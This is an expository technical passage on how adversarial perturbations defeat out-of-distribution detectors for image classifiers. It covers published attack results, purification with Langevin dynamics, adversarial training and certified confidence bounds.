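The goals of detecting altered images and detecting OOD inputs conflict when someone alters a familiar image. Feinman and colleagues want a detector to flag the altered image, but in tests of robust OOD detection, flagging it is a mistake because it still shows a familiar class.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of OOD detectors with perturbations of up to 8/255. This table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over eight OOD datasets. ALOE and ATD are detectors trained to resist attacks.

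| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, top probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, top probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that did best without an attack had an AUROC of 0.000 when both the CIFAR-10 and the OOD images were altered, which means it scored practically every OOD image as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image. Altering both is an especially hard test because it moves the two sets of scores towards and then past each other. The comparison does not include the output energy or any detector that samples.

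Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed that an attack has to target the detector itself to test it properly. Earlier researchers had tested a defence called OSAD by attacking its classifier, and its detection AUROC under that attack was 0.813. When the attack targeted the detection score, the AUROC fell to 0.544.

Ledda and colleagues attacked the sampling methods that the comparison left out. They trained on CIFAR-10, used CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles of five networks, and DUQ, which measures the distance to class centres in a single run. Without an attack, all the methods detected OOD images adequately. As the limit on changes to the images rose towards 8/255, they lost this ability, and some began to reject familiar images before the altered OOD ones.

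Ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout, but they were the easiest to fool in experiments by Ledda and colleagues. On familiar images, attacks at 8/255 reduced the ensemble's variance to about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. Lowering the uncertainty alone was also easier than forcing a wrong prediction as well. To change the prediction, an attack has to move the image across a decision boundary, where the samples disagree most. An attacker who only wants an OOD image to look familiar can push it further into whichever class the network already prefers. The experiments did not test underconfidence attacks.

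Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested whether better Bayesian inference would help. One of their methods was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but samples the weights almost exactly from their posterior distribution. To score each method, they mixed equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, rejected the most uncertain 0%, 1%, and so on up to 99%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images. Every OOD image counts as an error, and random rejection scores 50. They altered only the OOD images, by up to 0.3 per pixel for the digit networks and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

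| Familiar and OOD data | Samples from | No attack | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| Digits, clothing | Dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Dropout | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |

Dropout's score of 15.3 on CIFAR-10 is even worse than it looks. Feng and colleagues say that possible scores range from 12.5 to 87.5, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. Accuracy actually follows a curve, because each rejection leaves fewer images, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on familiar images scores between about 15.6 and 84.4. The network misclassifies about 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so a score of 15.3 means that the detector rejected nearly all the familiar images before the altered house numbers.

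Almost exact sampling did better, but it still ended below chance. The single-step attack barely affected dropout on CIFAR-10, so testing with only this attack would have made the detector look robust.

Several earlier studies had reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks. Feng and colleagues examined the code from four of these studies and found errors that weakened the attacks or distorted the results. In one case, digit classifiers sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had reportedly kept 97.0% accuracy under attack, but their accuracy was 2.2% after the errors were corrected. A common error was applying softmax twice, which gives an attack misleading gradients.

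Newer papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that attacks make OOD detection fail, and criticises earlier detectors for wrongly flagging altered familiar images. It draws on adversarial training and on methods that arrange hidden vectors on a hypersphere. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) proposes a defence based on smoothing.

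### Removing the alteration with Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics can also serve as a defence. Hill and colleagues ran it on the pixels of an image before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, a technique called purification. They trained the energy function separately, on unlabelled images. As the chain runs, its state depends less and less on the starting image, including the attacker's alteration.

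Purification works because the chain stays in one low-energy region for a long time, so small details, including the adversarial perturbation, fade before the class does. Slow movement between regions is a fault in a sampler, but this defence depends on it, because a chain that reached its stationary distribution would also erase the object in the image.

On CIFAR-10, purification with 1,500 Langevin steps gave 54.9% accuracy under an attack that accounted for the purification and had a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifier alone scored 0% under a simpler attack. A standard form of adversarial training reached 45.8%, and an improved form reached 62.5%. Purification reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 84.1%. It also takes a lot of computation. Hill and colleagues averaged 150 chains per image to get stable predictions, a total of 225,000 Langevin steps.

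With chains of up to 100 steps, accuracy under attack stayed close to zero. Purification also needs an energy model that still produces realistic images over long runs, and many don't. With JEM's energy and classifier, 1,500 steps raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 23.8%, even though the attack wasn't designed to get around the purification. The model from Hill and colleagues reached 78.9% under the same attack.

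The 54.9% figure is an upper limit on the defence's robustness, because the attack approximated the effect of the 1,500 steps instead of computing it exactly. The tests also measured classification, not OOD detection. Purification could harm a detector, since it moves every image towards lower energy and would make an OOD image look more like the training data. A detector would need to score the original image or measure how far purification moved it.

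### Training against attacks

Adversarial training alters inputs during training and teaches the network to handle them correctly. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, which applies this method to both familiar images and outliers. ALOE trains the classifier to give altered outliers equal probabilities for all classes. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the original tests on CIFAR-10 limited alterations to only 1/255. When they trained and tested ALOE at 8/255, it did worse than chance at telling altered outliers from altered familiar images.

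Their own detector, ATD, takes features from a classifier that has already had adversarial training. A separate network learns to distinguish features of familiar images from those of outliers and from artificial OOD features produced by a generator. The artificial features give the detector more varied examples than a fixed set of outliers would.

ATD had by far the best AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10, at 0.693, down from 0.943 without an attack. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.553, barely better than chance. Stronger attacks might lower these numbers further, since Azizmalayeri and colleagues relied mainly on one type of attack, though they ran it for 100 steps against ATD and only 10 against the other methods.

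Widening the region that a detector accepts around the familiar data protects familiar inputs from rejection but makes it easier for OOD inputs to be accepted. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that training on altered familiar points widened this region, while training on altered OOD points shrank it where OOD examples were nearby.

Defences for uncertainty estimates have received much less attention. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier study that proposed any.

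### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate proves that no change within the limit can raise a score above a stated value, so it also holds against later attacks. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certify a classifier's top probability around OOD images using interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If a unit computes 2u − v, with u between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper bound on the top probability, and training lowers that bound for a large collection of outliers.

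For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the method guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 classifier would assign no class a probability above 22.7% if each pixel value changed by at most 0.01. A completely uncertain classifier would assign 10% to each of the ten classes. The guarantees also applied to kinds of OOD data absent from the network's training data. A digit classifier separated letters from digits very well, although its training outliers included no letters.

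The limit of 0.01 is about a third of 8/255. In the calculation with an average gradient of 0.05, it would move a score by 1.5 instead of 4.8. For digits, the certified limit was 0.3. The method needs outliers for training, and Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million images. Some of these resembled CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on many familiar images. They therefore applied the guaranteed bound only to the easier outliers, which improved ordinary detection but gave fewer guarantees.

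Earlier work reports almost no loss of classification accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a later method and reports certificates with no loss of accuracy or of detection performance on unaltered images. A certificate around an OOD image limits how confident the network can become when an attacker alters that image, but it does not stop an attacker from making a familiar image look OOD.

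### Hidden-layer detectors without an attack test

The attack studies above cover dropout variance, ensembles, sampled weights, softmax confidence and distances between hidden vectors. None tests the free energy of a Boltzmann machine, the energy of a Hopfield or predictive coding network, the cosine spread of dropout vectors, the speed or path of settling, or the disagreement between a language model's answers under hidden noise. There is no evidence here that any of these measures would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked, and there is reason to expect that some would not.

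For a restricted Boltzmann machine with binary inputs, the gradient of the free energy has an exact formula:

∂F/∂v_i = −a_i − Σ_j W_ij σ(x_j)

An attacker would not need to estimate it. The inputs can only be 0 or 1, so the attacker would need a limit on how many may flip. For continuous inputs, Sekimoto and Yasuda's search found an input with a lower free energy than any training image. This was in effect an attack with no limit on the size of the change.

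Sample spread in such a machine may also be easy to lower. With 3,072 continuous inputs and weights averaging 0.05 in size, changing each input by 8/255 can shift the drive of one hidden unit by 4.8, which is enough to reduce a unit's variance from 0.25 to about 0.008. Saturating a whole layer would be harder, because different units may need opposite changes to the same pixel.

A count of settling steps changes only in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. This is weak protection, because the attacker can instead target a smooth quantity that tends to change with the count, such as the distance from a familiar attractor. In Perski's one-layer network with additive noise, the spread is the same for every input, so an attacker can't change it, but it also can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

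Tests on language models need a different kind of limit, because words cannot be changed by 8/255 as pixel values can. A test would have to specify which rewordings an attacker may use and check that they keep the question's meaning, since a detector hasn't necessarily failed if the rewording changed the question.
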